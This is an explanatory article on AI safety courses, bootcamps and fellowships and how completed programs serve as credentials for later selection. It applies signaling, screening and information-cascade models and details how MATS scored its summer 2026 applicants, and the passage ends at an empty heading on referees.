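# Completed AI safety courses and fellowships as credentials for the next program

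## The courses, bootcamps and fellowships, and the order people take them in

AI safety is the field of research and policy work to reduce the risks, including catastrophic ones, from advanced artificial intelligence. People often enter it through a series of short programs run by nonprofits and, more recently, by AI companies. They usually start with an introductory course, may go on to a bootcamp (an intensive technical training of a few weeks), and then take one or more fellowships, in which they do research for a fixed term under an experienced mentor. This order is called the program ladder, though not everyone follows it. A program listed on a CV becomes a credential when the people selecting participants for the next program, or an employer, read it as evidence of ability or commitment.

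Many people now complete AI safety fellowships. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a survey of what people in the field had written about hiring over roughly three years, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research fellowships in 2026. MATS, one of the most prestigious research fellowships, has trained a little over 630 researchers in its whole history, according to MATS (2026). BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, puts the number of people working to make AI go well at "only a few thousand". The survey's estimate dates from the spring, so it is a forecast, and someone who finishes two fellowships in one year presumably counts twice. The survey also found 15 to 20 governance fellowships and gives a rough estimate of somewhere in the mid-hundreds of graduates a year, who may or may not be included in the larger figure.

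Using each program as a credential for the next raises three worries. Credentials may be inflating, so that applicants now need more prior programs to get the same place or job, even though the work requires no more skill. The path to a first job may be getting longer. Employers may also be leaving their screening to the fellowships, so that the people who select fellows effectively decide who gets hired later.

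### Introductory courses and bootcamps

BlueDot's courses are free and online, and take 25 to 40 hours. Participants take them in cohorts, either in one intensive week or part-time over several. Most begin with a course called AGI Strategy, on where AI is heading and what would make it go well, and then specialize in technical safety, AI governance or biosecurity. People have to apply, but *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide for newcomers, assumes that getting in is easy, though it gives no acceptance rate. BlueDot counts more than 10,000 alumni.

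BlueDot Impact has also added a program for a later stage. Its *Programs* page lists an eight-week Deep Field Fellowship, full-time and in person in San Francisco from February 2027, with flights, housing and food covered. BlueDot on a CV may therefore soon mean either a week of online discussion or a two-month residential fellowship.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is the standard technical bootcamp. ARENA (2026) scheduled its ninth round for five weeks in London in October and November 2026, with the first week optional for people who already know the basics of neural networks. Participants build and train their own transformer, the network design behind today's language models, then study reinforcement learning (training by reward) and methods for testing what models can do. Much of the work is pair programming on set exercises, and the course ends with a one-week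 research project. ARENA pays no stipend but covers travel, visas, housing and food. Applicants complete a form, a coding assessment and an interview, and participants must attend everything after the first week.

The round had about 30 places, and ARENA reported 26 in-person participants in the previous round. ARENA also publishes its materials and runs a Slack group for people who study alone, so far more people can learn the content than can list the bootcamp as a credential.

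### Part-time research programs

The next programs offer a first research project that people can do without leaving a job or a degree. In the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), mentees work remotely for three months, at 5 to 20 hours a week, on a project that a professional in the field proposes and supervises (*Research program for AI risks*). They need a relevant technical or policy background, but many have no research experience when they start. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026.

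SPAR's selectivity is hard to express as one number because each mentor chooses separately and applicants may apply to several projects. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that in fall 2025, places went to 13 percent of people who applied to one or two projects, 20 percent of those who applied to three to five, and 33 percent of those who applied to six to ten. Taking the middle of each band and treating applications as independent, each application had about a 5 to 9 percent chance of success. Individual projects received between five and 249 applications. A SPAR place is evidence that one mentor considered the applicant a good match, and partly evidence of the applicant's persistence.

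AI Safety Camp works similarly. AI Safety Camp (2025) announced a three-month online program, from January to April 2026, in which teams work on projects chosen in advance. Project leads are applicants with an idea and some research experience, and they review applications and pick their own teams. Members commit ten hours a week. The organizers present the camp as a way for newcomers to test their fit for the field, and stress that it reaches people outside the usual hubs of London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Neither SPAR nor the camp pays participants. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* rates the camp as harder to enter than SPAR.

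### Full-time fellowships

The more advanced programs are full-time, paid and usually in person. The most competitive are late-stage fellowships, whose graduates should be ready for a job in the field.

MATS runs for twelve weeks in Berkeley and London. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS (2026) offered $6,400 a month, along with housing, meals, travel and a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks. Fellows work on a research project with one or more mentors, many of whom work at the leading AI companies, and with support from a research manager. Selection has three stages, according to the MATS application page. In the first, everyone submits written answers, names two referees and takes a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants to the empirical track who advance then take one or two standardized assessments, including a coding test of three to five hours. In the last stage,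 mentors read the applications to their own research streams, often interview applicants or set them further tasks, and rank the ones they want. MATS then matches applicants with mentors using the rankings from both.

Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, runs the Astra fellowship. Its *Astra Fellowship* page describes a five-month program with a stipend of $8,400 a month, an empirical stream, a strategy and governance stream, and staff who help fellows find jobs afterwards. Applicants need no prior experience in AI safety. The current round runs from September 2026 to February 2027.

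The AI company Anthropic runs a four-month program in which fellows work on empirical safety questions that its researchers pitch to them. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* listing gives a weekly stipend of $3,850 in the United States. Over a month, that is more than twice the cash that MATS pays, though MATS also provides housing.

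Governance has its own fellowships. At the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, fellows spend two weeks surveying the field, then choose their own research topic with a supervisor. They may produce anything from a journal article to an op-ed. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* (2026) offers £12,000 for three months. Applicants complete a written application and a short abstract reasoning test, then a paid work test, then an interview and reference checks. ERA, in Cambridge, takes technical and governance researchers for ten weeks and pays £10,000. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship* page, roughly the top 20 percent of applicants reach a first interview and fewer reach a second, so the share who get a place must be well under a fifth.

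Estimates of the top programs' acceptance rates vary somewhat. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts many research fellowships below 3 percent, based on research its author had not yet published. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates 3 to 10 percent for the full-time programs, with MATS at about 5 percent for summer 2026. The lowest rate supported by applicant counts is for Anthropic's fall 2025 cohort, which had 32 participants from more than 2,000 applications, or at most 1.6 percent.

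### The readiness grid

Two sources from 2026 put these programs in order, and they disagree in places. The guide for newcomers has four levels: BlueDot, then technical training such as ARENA, then part-time unpaid fellowships, then full-time paid ones. It covers only technical research. A "readiness grid" published on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many people in the field use, has a row for each stage of readiness and a column for each track, since a person can be ready for a fellowship in one kind of work but unsuited to an equally demanding one in another. The table shows some of the grid's entries.

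| Stage | Technical research | Policy and governance | Generalist, operations and communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Open activities, no selection | Hackathons, self-study | Policy sprints, replies to government consultations | Writing in public, running a local event |
| 1. Foundations, low bar | BlueDot's alignment course, ML4Good (a short bootcamp) | BlueDot's governance course | BlueDot Context Week |
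| 2. First mentored research | SPAR, ARENA, AI Safety Camp, ERA | GovAI, ERA's governance track, MATS's policy track | Tarbell (journalism), Pathfinder (university organizing) |
| 3. Competitive, usually full-time | MATS, Astra, Anthropic Fellows | Horizon (placements in Washington), TechCongress | Jobs, incubators for new organizations |

The grid's author filled it in with the help of an AI model, placed programs partly by impression, and conceded that anyone could dispute a given placement. One commenter objected strongly to SPAR and AI Safety Camp sharing a box with ERA. The commenter instead ranked part-time unpaid programs lowest, full-time paid programs above them, and a small elite tier at the top.

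The objection is a good one, because ERA pays a stipend, interviews a minority of its applicants and takes up ten full-time weeks, while SPAR accepts people for as little as five hours a week. The same objection could be made to GovAI's place in the second stage. ARENA is also an odd fit there, because it is mostly taught exercises with a week of research at the end. The grid is useful for showing how participants see the field, and its broad stages are more reliable than its individual boxes. Selectors would be wrong to treat two programs in the same box as equal evidence.

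MATS has also opened a program above its own fellowship, a Residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 experienced researchers a year.

People do not always move upward through these stages. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes a researcher with a PhD on AI alignment who had completed MATS and LASR Labs, another technical fellowship, before coming to ERA, and who was teaching BlueDot courses at the same time. On the grid, that is a step down from the third stage to the second, though it may not have been for someone changing subject. Others skip the lower stages. The guide for newcomers advises machine learning researchers with several publications to apply only to the top fellowships, or straight to jobs. Formal prerequisites are rare, and MATS says it welcomes technical researchers with no machine learning experience if they show strong reasoning and research potential.

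### Admission, completion and performance

A selector who sees a program on a CV may learn that the person was admitted, that they finished, or that they did well there. CVs seldom distinguish between these. The ERA biography just mentioned uses the word "completed", but a reader who knows how few applicants MATS takes will probably be more impressed that its author was admitted.

Admission to an open course means little as a credential because the course turns few people away. A BlueDot certificate mainly shows that its holder spent 25 to 40 hours on the subject and finished the course, which is some evidence of interest and basic knowledge. According to the guide for newcomers, the certificate improves a person's chances at later programs, nearly all of which are more selective, but this is its author's judgment and isn't based on admissions data.

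Admission to a selective fellowship, by contrast, counts for more than finishing it. By the time MATS makes an offer, the applicant has passed a reasoning test, often a long coding test, and a comparison with the other applicants for the same mentor. A fellow with a stipend, free housing and a mentor has little reason to leave after six weeks, so most of what the line on the CV conveys was already true on the day of the offer. SPAR even uses MATS as a benchmark on its *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda* page, where it asks for mentors whose research experience matches that of "a late PhD student or a MATS scholar".

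ARENA falls between the two. Its coding test and interview make admission informative, and its attendance rule means graduates have covered the material.

Evidence that someone did well is harder to find on a CV. The most obvious sign is the extension that several fellowships offer to their stronger participants. According to MATS's *Winter 2026* page, fellows who show strong research potential may apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funding. In a recruitment notice, MATS (2025) put the share of fellows who continue at about 75 percent, so even if the places went strictly to the best, an extension would show only that a fellow was not in the bottom quarter of the cohort. Not having one is ambiguous too, since the remaining quarter includes anyone who left for a job. ERA reserves its extensions, which are funded positions of six months or more, for its "top fellows", and these may be a stronger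 sign if the group is small.

Publications are also a weak sign of distinction, because so many fellows have them. Over 65 percent of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship, and SPAR says most of its projects lead to papers or preprints with mentees as co-authors. A paper's quality, or the fellow's share in it, therefore distinguishes fellows more than having published at all. The guide for newcomers gives much more weight to a fellow's output than to listing the fellowship on a résumé. It ranks a paper in the main program of a leading machine learning conference above a workshop paper or preprint, and first authorship above a later place in the author list.

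## What a completed program can tell the next selector

A selector who reads "ARENA, then MATS" on a CV is trying to judge something the CV can't show, such as whether the applicant will do good research with little supervision. Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1960s, mostly with schools and universities in mind. Their theories suggest that a finished program may be informative because the person learned something there, because the program picked them over weaker applicants, or because finishing took effort that a weaker applicant would not have made. A program with mentors may also be informative because an experienced researcher watched the person work.

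### Skill, selection, effort and observation

*Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) treats schooling and training as investments that raise later earnings. On this view, completing a program is evidence of ability because graduates can do things they couldn't do before. This applies best to bootcamps such as ARENA, whose participants spend weeks writing the kind of code that later programs test. An introductory course teaches the field's vocabulary and main arguments, which a motivated reader could pick up alone in a few weekends. Fellows presumably learn a good deal about research, but it is hard to say how much because fellowships choose people who were already promising. Technical skill is also the easiest thing to test directly. Someone who worked through ARENA's free materials at home can pass the same coding test as a graduate, so a selector who has the test score learns little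 more about skill from an ARENA credential.

In *The Theory of "Screening," Education, and the Distribution of Income*, Stiglitz (1975) argued that schools have to sort students for their own purposes, because teaching is scarce and people benefit from different courses, and that employers then learn from the sorting. MATS likewise has to choose among applicants because mentors have limited time, and other selectors can then use its choice. Selection therefore counts most as evidence for competitive fellowships, less for ARENA and hardly at all for open courses. Stiglitz also pointed out that if students could not fail, everyone would try for the best school and admissions committees would have to do the screening. Fellowships seem to come close to that, since people have little reason to leave them early.

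Effort is the subject of signaling theory. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined a form of education that teaches nothing. Employers can still learn from it if weaker workers find it harder to finish, because then only stronger workers will think it worth doing. Spence counted time and unpleasantness as burdens, as well as money. An introductory course therefore takes little effort for someone who enjoys reading about AI risk. Effort is probably most informative in long, unpaid programs such as SPAR and ARENA. It is least informative in the best-paid fellowships, since accepting a generous stipend doesn't take unusual commitment.

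MATS openly offers a credential. In a job notice, *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026), it says it plans to solve the field's shortage of talent "through training, credentials, and community". But in its advice to applicants, MATS suggests that people who mainly want a résumé line reconsider applying. These positions are compatible, because the credential is worth more to other selectors if people who want only the credential don't apply.

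The mentor, by contrast, observes the work itself. Stiglitz noted that teachers learn a great deal about students while teaching them, though not in a large lecture. Teachers on an introductory course see only some hours of discussion, and those on a bootcamp see a few weeks of exercises, many done in pairs, while a MATS mentor sees twelve weeks of research. The 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders MATS interviewed in late 2025 put more weight on having worked with a candidate, or on a calibrated reference, than on credentials, interviews or publications. A calibrated reference comes from someone who has supervised many comparable people and whose judgment the reader trusts. Ordinary academic references were of little use to them because professors tend to call all their students brilliant.

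The interviewees thought three months was often too short for even a good mentor to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. The mentor's view also doesn't appear on the CV, so the next selector has to ask for it.

These explanations can all be true of the same program. In the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, the economist Andrew Weiss described signaling and screening models as extensions of human capital theory. A selector who wants good fellows may not care whether ARENA made an applicant good or admitted someone who was already good. The difference starts to matter when the applicant lists several programs. Two programs that teach different things leave a person with more skill than one, but a second admissions decision adds information only if the second program checked something for itself.

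### Why higher stakes can require more programs

Signaling theory can also explain how many programs selectors come to expect. Suppose each program takes a strong applicant four weeks of effort and a weak one eight, because the weak applicant is slower at the same exercises. (Spence's example has the same two-to-one ratio.) Both value a fellowship place at 12 weeks of effort, and selectors can tell them apart only by counting programs.

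If selectors expect one program, the weak applicant spends eight weeks to get something worth 12 weeks, so the requirement deters nobody. If they expect two, the weak applicant would need 16 weeks and gives up. The strong applicant can finish both in eight weeks and still come out four weeks ahead, so expecting two programs separates the strong applicant from the weak one.

Now suppose the place becomes worth 22 weeks, perhaps because the stipend rises or because fellows go on to better jobs. Two programs no longer deter the weak applicant, who would spend 16 weeks to gain 22. Selectors now have to expect three, which take the weak applicant 24 weeks and the strong one 12. The fellowship requires no more skill than before and the applicants are the same, but the strong ones now need an extra program. Credential inflation could therefore happen simply because the places became more desirable.

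More generally, if a place is worth V weeks, requiring n programs separates the two applicants when 8n is more than V and 4n is less than V. At 22 weeks, three, four or five programs would work. In Spence's model, too, many different cutoffs can persist, and the higher ones sort people no better than the lower ones. Selectors learn nothing more by requiring five programs instead of three, but a strong applicant then spends 20 weeks instead of 12.

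Spence also showed that a requirement can persist even when it conveys no information about applicants. If selectors assume that anyone without a certain program is weak, and the program takes little enough time and money, then both strong and weak applicants will complete it. Nobody applies without it, so selectors never see evidence against their assumption. In AI safety, introductory courses are the most likely example because they are free and short, although people still learn something from finishing one.

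The example rests on several assumptions, most importantly that weak applicants take longer to finish a program. If both kinds of applicant spent four weeks, no number of programs would separate them. A small difference may not be enough either. If the weak applicant spent five weeks per program and the place were worth 12 weeks of work, two programs would take the weak applicant only ten weeks, too few to deter them, while three would take the strong applicant 12, as much as the place is worth. If the place were worth 22 weeks, selectors would need five programs where three were enough before. As finishing gets easier for everyone, selectors have to require more programs, or the requirement stops separating applicants.

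The burden of completing a program can also depend on money and free time. Suppose a strong applicant supports a family and would lose wages, so each program is a burden equivalent to ten weeks, while a weaker applicant with savings and an empty summer might count it as only five. If selectors expect two programs for a place worth 12 weeks, the strong applicant drops out because the total burden is 20 weeks, and the weaker one goes ahead because it is only ten. Stipends and free housing reduce this problem, but they also lower the burden for everyone, so the information a paid program gives selectors has to come more from its admissions decision.

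The example also assumes that applicants know how strong they are. Many newcomers don't, and AI Safety Camp presents itself partly as a way to find out. A weak applicant who expects to be good at research will still apply, at least the first time.

For a completed program to work as a signal, selectors must also lack a better way to judge ability. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) changes Spence's model so that some employers can partly see how good a worker is. Some strong workers then skip the education, and the better-informed employers hire them. A mentor who can judge an applicant's code or papers well is in the same position as those employers, and has less need to rely on completed programs.

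The programs may help selectors without benefiting applicants overall. In Spence's original numerical example, if half of the workers are strong, everyone would be better off without the signal, including the strong workers who acquire it. Strong workers can benefit from the signal if they are a minority, as strong applicants to competitive fellowships probably are.

### Counting one admission twice

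Screening has a different problem, which is that even a selective program can admit many people who aren't strong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants are strong, and a program admits half of them and 5 percent of the other 900. It then admits 50 strong applicants and 45 others, so the chance that an admitted person is strong is 53 percent, up from 10 percent before screening. The numbers are invented, but the overall admission rate of 9.5 percent is within the range given in the guide for newcomers for full-time fellowships.

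Suppose all 95 apply to a second program. If it assesses them from scratch, as accurately as the first program did but without repeating its mistakes, it admits 25 of the strong ones and about two of the others. Someone with both credentials then has a 92 percent chance of being strong. If the second program instead admits all 95 because they completed the first, the chance stays at 53 percent.

| What the second program does | Strong people admitted | Others admitted | Share who are strong |
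|---|---|---|---|
| Assesses everyone from scratch | 25 | about 2 | 92% |
| Takes a random half on trust, assesses the rest | about 38 | about 24 | 61% |
| Takes everyone on trust | 50 | 45 | 53% |

These three cases look identical on a CV. A reader who assumes that both programs judged applicants independently will put the probability at 92 percent in all of them. In the last case, that reader expects about eight of the 95 people to be weaker than they look, when 45 are. Even partial copying removes much of the information in a second acceptance. In the middle row, where the second program checks only half of its applicants, its acceptance raises the probability from 53 to just 61 percent. Two programs' evidence can also overlap without copying. If both use a similar timed reasoning test, someone who is unusually good at such tests may get through twice.

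The first program turned away half of the strong applicants. If a selector also requires a second, independent program that does the same, the resulting pool is very good but leaves out 75 of the 100 strong people.

CVs also leave out failed applications. Suppose that people can apply up to six times, with the same chances each time, and stop when they get in. Nearly all strong applicants eventually succeed, but so do 26 percent of the others. The probability that a successful applicant is strong falls from 53 percent with one application to 29 percent with up to six. This problem is clearest at SPAR, where people can apply to many projects at once.

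The work of applying limits this. At the same admission rates, a strong applicant needs two attempts on average and a weak one needs 20. A selective program can therefore create the difference in effort that Spence's theory requires, even if the program itself is equally easy for everyone. But the difference has to be large enough to discourage weak applicants. In an earlier round, MATS estimated that its general application took one to two hours. Twenty applications would take 20 to 40 hours, about as long as a BlueDot course, so the later tests and interviews probably discourage people more than the form does.

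Experiments suggest that readers do make the double-counting mistake. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) found that many people treat overlapping reports as if they were independent. In the main task, participants guessed how many items were in an imaginary container. They saw one computer's estimate, followed by reports that each averaged that estimate with a new one. The experimenters told them how the reports were made and paid them for accuracy. Participants could have worked out the new estimates, but many took the reports at face value and so counted the first computer's estimate several times.

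Enke and Zimmermann found that the median participant scored 0.68 on a scale from 0 (no double counting) to 1 (complete double counting). Higher pay barely helped, with a median of 0.65. In a simpler version of the task, the median fell to zero, which suggests that people double count because the overlap is hard to think through, not because they don't care about the answer.

Other results are more mixed. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) summarizes an experiment in which people who could see every earlier decision came closer to reasoning correctly, while people in a more complicated network mostly double-counted. The paper also adds an experiment of its own to the evidence that people miss such overlaps. None of these experiments involved fellowship applications. Selectors have a harder task in one respect, because nobody tells them how far MATS relied on an applicant's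 earlier place at SPAR.

### Information cascades

Selectors can also end up copying one another without reasoning badly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how this happens in an information cascade, where people sensibly ignore what they know themselves and follow earlier decisions.

Suppose several selectors consider the same applicant in turn. The applicant is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each selector forms a private impression that is right three times in four. Selectors can see earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. The first selector has only a private impression and follows it. If the first selector accepts, a second selector with a good impression also accepts. A second selector with a bad impression has exactly balanced evidence and tosses a coin.

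A third selector who sees two acceptances knows that the first selector's impression was good and that the second's probably was. One bad impression can't outweigh that, so the third accepts the applicant regardless of their own impression. The fourth therefore learns nothing from the third's decision and accepts for the same reason, as does every later selector, all relying on the first two decisions.

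If each selector's impression is right 75 percent of the time, the selectors settle on the correct decision in about 81 percent of cases, which is barely better than one selector deciding alone. If they shared their impressions, a long line of selectors would almost always decide correctly.

The 1992 paper applies the idea to hiring. A job applicant who gets early offers can become a "star" whom other employers then pursue, while a gap in a résumé can deter employers because it suggests that others rejected the applicant. Fellowship applicants are more likely to benefit from a cascade than be hurt by one, since CVs list acceptances but not rejections.

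A cascade differs from double counting in how confident people become. Selectors who understand that later acceptances may be copies don't grow more certain as the acceptances pile up, so a small amount of new evidence, such as a poor work test, can change their minds. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, contrast this with models in which people take every earlier decision as independent. There, confidence keeps growing even when the decision is wrong. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, which models a person combining their own judgment with an AI system's, makes a related distinction. (*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that overlap does harm in two ways: the second source contributes less, and the person counts the shared part twice.)

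Checking applicants also takes time, which makes copying more tempting. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that in the simple model, if forming an impression takes any effort at all, only the first person does it and everyone else copies. The last row of the table shows this case, where the second program accepts everyone without checking.

The model only partly fits AI safety programs. MATS, for one, collects its own evidence through tests. The usual order of programs also reduces the risk of copying. In the 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be best for the least accurate judges to decide first, because a more accurate judge who comes later will trust their own evidence and can break a cascade. They doubted that this order would arise on its own, but AI safety programs roughly follow it, with open courses first and the most thorough selection near the end. The risk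 of copying is greater after that point, when an employer may reasonably think that MATS judged the applicant better than the employer could with one more interview.

### The case for relying on past programs

In these examples, past programs still give selectors useful information about an applicant. Even when the second program copies the first, a graduate has a 53 percent chance of being strong, compared with 10 percent for an applicant picked at random. The mistake is to count the second program on the CV as new evidence.

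Participation in past programs is also easy to check and hard to fake. MATS can confirm whether an applicant was a fellow, but a selector has little way of telling whether an applicant who claims to care deeply about AI safety means it. Fellows can exaggerate what they did at MATS, but they must have passed its selection tests to get in.

Saving time may be the strongest argument. At 15 minutes each, a first reading of the applications to Anthropic's fall 2025 cohort would take at least 500 hours, or more than twelve weeks of one person's full-time work. If a selector in the earlier example had time to look closely at only 95 of the 1,000 applicants, choosing the first program's graduates would turn up 50 strong people, compared with nine or ten if the selector chose at random.

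Individual employers, left to themselves, may also screen too little. Stiglitz argued that a firm that works out who is good often can't keep that knowledge private, so other firms bid for the same people and the first firm gains little from its research. MATS depends on donations, so donors pay for information that every later selector can use. Screening can also do more than decide who gets a prize. In one of Stiglitz's examples, some workers can do a skilled job and others would produce nothing in it, and subsidizing screening could leave everyone better off. Research fellowships are similar when experienced mentors are scarce and a poor match takes up months of their time.

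Selectors can also learn from experience. In Spence's model, employers see how each round of hires turns out and revise what they believe about a credential, so a fellowship that keeps producing weak graduates should eventually lose its reputation. But selectors learn only about the people they accept. In the example with 1,000 applicants, a selector who accepts only the first program's graduates will find out that about half of them are strong, but never that 50 of the people it rejected were strong too.

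## How admissions teams use an applicant's earlier programs

Few AI safety programs have formal prerequisites, so an earlier program usually helps indirectly. Either the applicant did research there that earns points under a scoring rule, or they met a mentor who can now give them a reference.

### Stated prerequisites

MATS came close to having a formal prerequisite for its summer 2025 cohort, MATS 8.0. In its call for applications, MATS wanted applicants to understand the field as well as someone who had completed BlueDot's alignment course, then part of the AI Safety Fundamentals series. People could apply without having taken the course, but MATS expected anyone it admitted to complete it before training began.

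People could take the course after getting an offer, so it was meant to make sure that fellows knew the basics, and having already finished it gave an applicant no formal advantage. When recruiting for summer 2026, MATS still used BlueDot's courses to describe how much an ideal applicant would know, but it no longer told admitted fellows to take one. For winter 2027, MATS's *Frequently asked questions* page tells applicants that they need no prior AI safety experience.

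Astra's standards vary by stream. Constellation opens the fellowship as a whole to newcomers, but according to a recruitment post, applicants to the strategy and governance stream should already have engaged with the field. The post's examples of junior applicants are MATS alumni and recent graduates of other safety fellowships, if previous mentors can vouch for their strategic thinking or research samples show it. Mid-career applicants can qualify with a background in policy or law and some exposure to AI safety, for instance through ERA or Pivotal, another research fellowship. None of these programs is compulsory, and several years of full-time work in the field would also be enough. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* page asks for deep familiarity with catastrophic risks from AI but doesn't specify how applicants should have acquired it.

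BlueDot Impact suggests taking AGI Strategy before Frontier AI Governance, and Technical AI Safety before the Project Sprint, a 30-hour course in which participants make a small technical contribution. On its *Technical AI Safety* page, BlueDot describes taking AGI Strategy first as "not required, but strongly recommended".

LASR Labs, which runs a 13-week fellowship in London, has no specific experience requirements, but it expects successful applicants to have done some relevant research, worked on machine learning in industry or started a PhD. Some past participants had never worked on AI safety research before the fellowship.

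| Program | Earlier study or experience | What the organizers ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, strategy and governance | Required, in any form | Prior engagement with AI safety |
| BlueDot, Frontier AI Governance | Preferred | AGI Strategy first |
| BlueDot, Technical AI Safety | Preferred | AGI Strategy first; a basic grasp of how language models are trained is required |
| BlueDot, Project Sprint | Preferred | Technical AI Safety first; coding experience is required |
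| SPAR | Preferred | Previous research always helps, but each mentor sets their own criteria |
| ARENA | Preferred | Python, some mathematics, and a good idea of how to contribute to technical safety |
| MATS | Not needed | Strong reasoning and research potential |
| Anthropic Fellows | Not needed | Ability to carry out research; no PhD, publications or machine learning experience necessary |
| LASR Labs | Not needed | Technical and research ability |
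| Astra, empirical | Not needed | Relevant technical experience |

None of these programs requires a particular earlier program. BlueDot's courses have the most explicit recommended order, probably because each course builds on the last. MATS and Anthropic reject more than 90% of applicants, so it is hard to infer much about who gets in from their lack of a prerequisite.

MATS's advice to applicants suggests that earlier programs help. It recommends SPAR or the PIBBSS fellowship for gaining research experience, and ARENA or ML4Good for improving technical skills. It also suggests independent research and public writing, which applicants can do without being admitted to a program.

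Selectors may also test what the courses teach. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025), who applied to seven programs, found that ERA's final interview called for a solid understanding of the field and of existential risk. An introductory course would be useful preparation, even if the interviewer never checked whether the applicant had taken one.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

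MATS (2026) gives the fullest account of how a fellowship scores its applicants. It is an unsigned web report, generated in May 2026 from internal application data, and it covers the tenth cohort, MATS 10.0, the first with a centralized review. Before that, each stream (a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda) largely reviewed its own applicants.

In the first stage, applicants described their background and motivation and chose the research tracks that interested them. A large language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard and suggested which streams might suit the rest. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 (90 percent) passed, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

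MATS's application form had applicants tick the kinds of AI safety engagement they'd had, such as a structured course or a research program, and write how long they had been involved. They were then supposed to name the specific programs, but a bug swapped the follow-up questions. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, people who ticked "research program" were asked about courses, and people who ticked "structured course" were asked about research programs. The answers are unreliable for anyone who didn't tick both. In that round, MATS often couldn't have learned from this part of the form whether someone had done SPAR or ARENA, although a CV would still have shown it.

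The same analysis suggests asking what the applicant built, published or contributed instead of using the checklist. Counting checked boxes can't distinguish someone who did one serious project from someone who did little in several programs.

Applicants also ranked risks from AI, and MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. A course such as AGI Strategy probably helps with this question, so its graduates may have benefited from the course whether or not they listed it.

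In the second stage, a language model graded the remaining applicants' materials against set rubrics. For the empirical track, MATS combined the grades into a composite score:

composite = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was itself a weighted average of machine learning engineering (50 percent), software engineering (30 percent) and mathematics (20 percent). The relevance multiplier was 1.0 for experience directly relevant to the streams the applicant had applied to, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. MATS chose the weights by judgment, without fitting them to data, according to its *Are the composite weights right?*

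For a small group of MATS applicants, having trained with a mentor could outweigh a low score. The top 600 or so applicants by composite score advanced to the third stage, but 804 people reached it. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* explains most of the difference. MATS added 118 applicants despite their lower scores and advanced 14 because of their coding tests. Another 14 had failed the second stage but were trainees of a mentor who ran a separate selection process. Eight of these trainees ended up on a stream's ranking, mostly through that process.

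In the third stage, applicants chose specific streams, and each stream's own reviewers read the applications. The reviewers showed active interest in 519 people, usually by inviting them to an interview or a work test, and ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126 of those 189, or 5.7 percent of all applicants, and waitlisted the other 63.

### What the relevance multiplier rewards

The multiplier can favor graduates of earlier safety programs even though it doesn't mention any program. Suppose three people apply to streams that study the inner workings of language models, and each scores 3 for research skills, 2 for technical execution, and 2 for soft skills. One did a SPAR project on the streams' subject, which counts as direct experience. Another did research on language models for a software company, which counts as adjacent, and the third has a doctorate in chemistry, which counts as distant.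 The scores and classifications are invented, but the weights are the ones MATS used.

| Research experience | Calculation | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR project on the streams' subject | 0.50 × 3 × 1.00 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.15 × 2 | 2.50 |
| Language model research at a company | 0.50 × 3 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.15 × 2 | 2.28 |
| Doctorate in chemistry | 0.50 × 3 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.15 × 2 | 1.90 |

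The chemist would need a research score of 5 to match the SPAR graduate. The gap of 0.6 is large compared with real applicants' scores. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, the average composite for first-time applicants is 1.51 across the whole pool and 2.44 among those who reached the third stage in the empirical track. The SPAR graduate would be about average for that stage, and the chemist would be well below average.

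A doctoral student who had studied the same subject at a university would also get the full 1.0. But a chemist who wants to change fields can't easily join a university lab for three months, whereas SPAR is part-time. The multiplier depends on the stream, so a SPAR project on AI policy probably wouldn't count as direct experience for streams that study the inside of a model.

Under this formula, a bootcamp helps less than a well-chosen research project. ARENA mainly teaches machine learning engineering, which makes up 17.5 percent of the composite, so raising the chemist's score in it by one point would add 0.175. A SPAR project would add 0.375 if it moved the chemist from distant to adjacent, and 0.6 if it moved them from distant to direct. But one short project may not change how a grader classifies years of work in chemistry.

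MATS has a reasonable case for the multiplier because a twelve-week fellowship leaves little time to learn a new subject. Mentors also seem to have preferred relevant experience before MATS quantified it. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account of an earlier round, reports that safety research experience mattered "a fair bit", especially if it was close to the mentor's interests.

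The rule conflicts somewhat with MATS's wish to attract people from other fields. In its call for the same cohort, MATS told applicants that many successful fellows came from subjects such as mathematics and physics. Applicants from these fields could still get in, but they lost 40 percent of their research score if the grader judged their research distant from the streams they had chosen.

### Referees from earlier programs

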